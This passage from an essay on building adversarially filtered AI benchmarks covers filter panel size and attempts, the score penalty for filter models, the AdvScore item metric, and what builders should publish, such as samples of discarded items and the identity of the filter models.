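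Builders can also make a test too hard. For ArXivLean, which asks for computer-checkable proofs of recent results, Dekoninck and colleagues had a reviewer keep only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in that form. Models scored near zero without this step, but the best models in their comparison scored between 36% and 47% on the reviewed September 2026 edition, a range where improvement is much easier to see.

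### How many models, how many attempts

A builder who filters on models has to decide how many to use. Using a single model takes little compute and is easy to document, but it lowers mainly that model's score and those of related models. It also gives little protection against better models. Ovcharov tried several versions of a filter against guessing from the answer options alone, and none worked against a stronger model. Ovcharov also saw signs that the surviving questions were harder for models that guess like the filter model, but this pattern came from 12 models and depended mainly on one of them.

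Adding models to the filtering panel reduces the penalty for each member. Li simulated panels that keep an item when fewer than half of the members solve it. On the programming test BigCodeBench, having a vote lowered a member's score by 4.07 points in a panel of eight and by 0.39 in a panel of 96. On MMLU, under a similar rule, it lowered the score by 6.48 points with eight members and by 1.03 with 64.

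The penalty from related models did not shrink in the same way, because larger random panels also contained more relatives of each member. It stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and between 0.25 and 1.26 on MMLU. A panel of eight models from different lines is therefore better than one of eight models from two or three companies. When one line made up half of a panel, Li found a modest disadvantage of 0.66 points for the other models of that line, but didn't test whether a more varied panel ranks models more accurately.

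These figures don't apply when a question is kept only if every model fails it, as with most questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Under that rule, every model on the panel scores zero on the selection attempt, whatever the panel's size. Each added model also makes the filter stricter and raises the share of faulty questions.

Giving the filter model more attempts at each item removes more of the items it failed by bad luck, so its rerun score falls towards zero. But items it never solves remain however often it tries, and an equally able model can solve some of them.

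In the invented pool, giving M four attempts at each item instead of one raised N's lead over M from 15 points to 19, even though the two models are equally able. With unlimited attempts, only the 300 items that M never solves would remain. N solves 60 of those, so it would score 20% and M would score 0%. Luck would no longer affect M's score, but the penalty specific to M would be at its largest.

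Li gives a rough comparison of the two parts. With eight voters on BigCodeBench, members lost 4.05 points on the answers that had counted as votes, but only 1.24 on their answers in a different prompt format. So about a third of the penalty carried over to answers not used in the selection. A rerun with the original prompts might show a larger share, since a model can fail persistently in one format and not in the other.

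A reasonable compromise is to run a varied panel of models several times and keep the items it solves less than half the time. Several attempts reduce the effect of luck, and the filter models still solve some of the retained items, so their scores start above the floor. The starting scores should come from new runs because some items are kept partly through bad luck, which makes scores from the filtering runs too low, as Engstrom and colleagues illustrate with coins.

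Builders can also give easy items less weight instead of removing them. Phang and colleagues suggest weighting items by how several different filter models select them, which may make rankings more stable but takes more computation and doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels. A simpler method, borrowed from opinion polling, is to keep every item the panel fails and a random tenth of those it solves, then count each solved item ten times when estimating the score on the whole pool. If builders remove all the easy items, they can't recover the missing information by reweighting the rest.

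### Using people's answers to sort the failures

Models can fail an item because they lack a skill that people have, because it is hard for everyone, or because its answer key is wrong. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed AdvScore to find items of the first kind. They collect answers from people and models and fit the probability that each one answers each item correctly:

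probability = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the section on trends, β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the item's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. An item's score is then

AdvScore = margin × (1 + discrimination) / (1 + disagreement).

The margin is the predicted success of skilled people minus that of skilled models, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. Discrimination measures how well the item separates strong from weak test-takers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper defines it as an integral that equals 1 − e^(−γ) when γ is positive. Disagreement measures how much predicted success rates vary among expert humans, who are at least one standard deviation above the average person.

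Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and skilled models have a 30% chance, with a discrimination of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.1. The item's AdvScore is 0.5 × 1.6 / 1.1 = 0.73. If the item is hard for everyone, with chances of 10% and 8%, the score is only 0.03. If the question is so ambiguous that skill doesn't help, γ is near zero, both chances are near 50%, and the score is also close to zero. A low AdvScore therefore doesn't distinguish a sound, very hard item from a faulty one. A builder also has to check γ, because a sound item should still favour the more skilled.

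The discount for disagreement is meant to penalise ambiguous questions, but it can miss them because it uses the fitted probabilities. If γ is zero, these are 50% for every expert, which counts as no disagreement. The discount also never lowered a whole dataset's score by more than about a tenth.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets written to be hard for models, including their own AdvQA. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its items.

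| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Bamboogle and FM2 have negative scores because skilled models do better on them than skilled people. Sung and colleagues repeated the calculation with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024 and found that both scores had been negative since 2022. TrickMe's score started highest and fell sharply, while AdvQA's fell least.

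AdvQA's lead is weaker evidence than the fall over time, which comes from adding newer models to the comparison. Some of AdvQA's human answers came from teams of three or four trivia experts, while crowdworkers answered the Bamboogle questions, and better human players produce a larger margin on any dataset. AdvQA's writers were also competing for prizes based on AdvScore.

The method suits tests of tasks that people can do but models can't. Most people would fail nearly every question on a test like Humanity's Last Exam, so builders would need answers from several specialists in each field. That is expensive, but checking the answer key properly takes much of the same work.

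### What to publish

The most useful addition to a filtered test is a random sample of the discarded items, with published scores on it for every later model. The builders can keep the questions private. Besides the scores, they need to know only what share of the candidate pool they discarded.

Suppose the test builders give one model a single attempt at each of 2,000 candidate questions, keep the 500 it fails and discard the 1,500 it answers correctly. They set aside a random sample of 300 discarded questions. The same model then retakes the 500 kept questions and the 300 sampled ones, and a later model takes both sets too.

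| Model | Retained set (25% of pool) | Sample of discards (75% of pool) | Estimated score on pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model, rerun | 12% | 96% | 75% |
| Later model | 36% | 92% | 78% |

The last column weights each score by its share of the pool, which gives the later model 0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 92% = 78%. The score on the published test triples, a gain of 24 points, but the score on the pool rises by only 3 points, so the excess gain is 21 points.

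A sample of 300 is barely large enough here. If the two models differ on about a tenth of the discarded items, sampling gives the 3-point gain a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points either way. The margin is this wide partly because the discards make up three quarters of the pool, and halving it would take a sample of about 800. Adding items takes little work, since the builders have already written them and a model has already matched their answer keys.

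Li uses the same weighting to calculate when results on an unmeasured part of a pool would reverse a comparison. In the example, the later model's 24-point lead on the retained quarter of the pool contributes 6 points to its lead on the full pool. If it trailed by more than 8 points on the discards, it would be the worse model overall, because 0.75 × 8 = 6. Builders who have no sample can still publish this threshold.

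*World Agent* (2026), a test of whether language models can keep a simulated world running, comes close to this practice. Its builders chose nine of 31 cases for their main comparison and report how far the average score on the nine differs from the average on all 31. The nine-case average is 0.011 lower for one of the models used in the selection and 0.020 lower for another. These small differences are reassuring, but the bias might be different for the six models that were run only after the selection. The builders also note that the subset preserves the order of the reference models, but this is weak evidence because they had excluded cases that didn't fit the expected order.

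Builders should also publish results for each item, so that anyone can rescore the models after a correction to the answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page gives these results for 1,734 mathematics problems and 104 models or other test-takers. Dekoninck and colleagues, who run MathArena, also publish the models' full answers and settings. For a filtered test, the records should include the panel's original votes and the rule for ties. For multiple choice, Ovcharov recommends publishing each model's ordinary score alongside its score when the question is hidden, after correcting for any habit of picking the same answer position.

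The filter models should take the finished test several times, and the starting score should be the average of these runs, reported with their spread. The runs should take place soon after release because companies withdraw old models. Including a model with downloadable weights among the filter models is sensible because anyone can rerun it years later.

Results tables should mark and separately list the filter models and, ideally, their close relatives. *JMedEthicBench* goes further and gives results for each of the five families used in its filtering. Two scored above the outside models, one about the same and two below. An average over all five would have hidden this spread, which points to differences between the families more than to a shared effect of the filter.

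OpenAI is unusually direct about this problem in FrontierScience, its test of expert-level science. It says that the builders discarded some tasks its internal models got right, and that it expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". *FrontierScience* (2026) adds that they rewrote other questions the models could answer. But the disclosure doesn't name the models. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. If GPT-5.2 or a closely related model was used to filter the questions, its real lead may be larger than one point. Naming the models and their versions, as *APEX-Accounting* does for its three, would have shown readers which scores to treat with caution.
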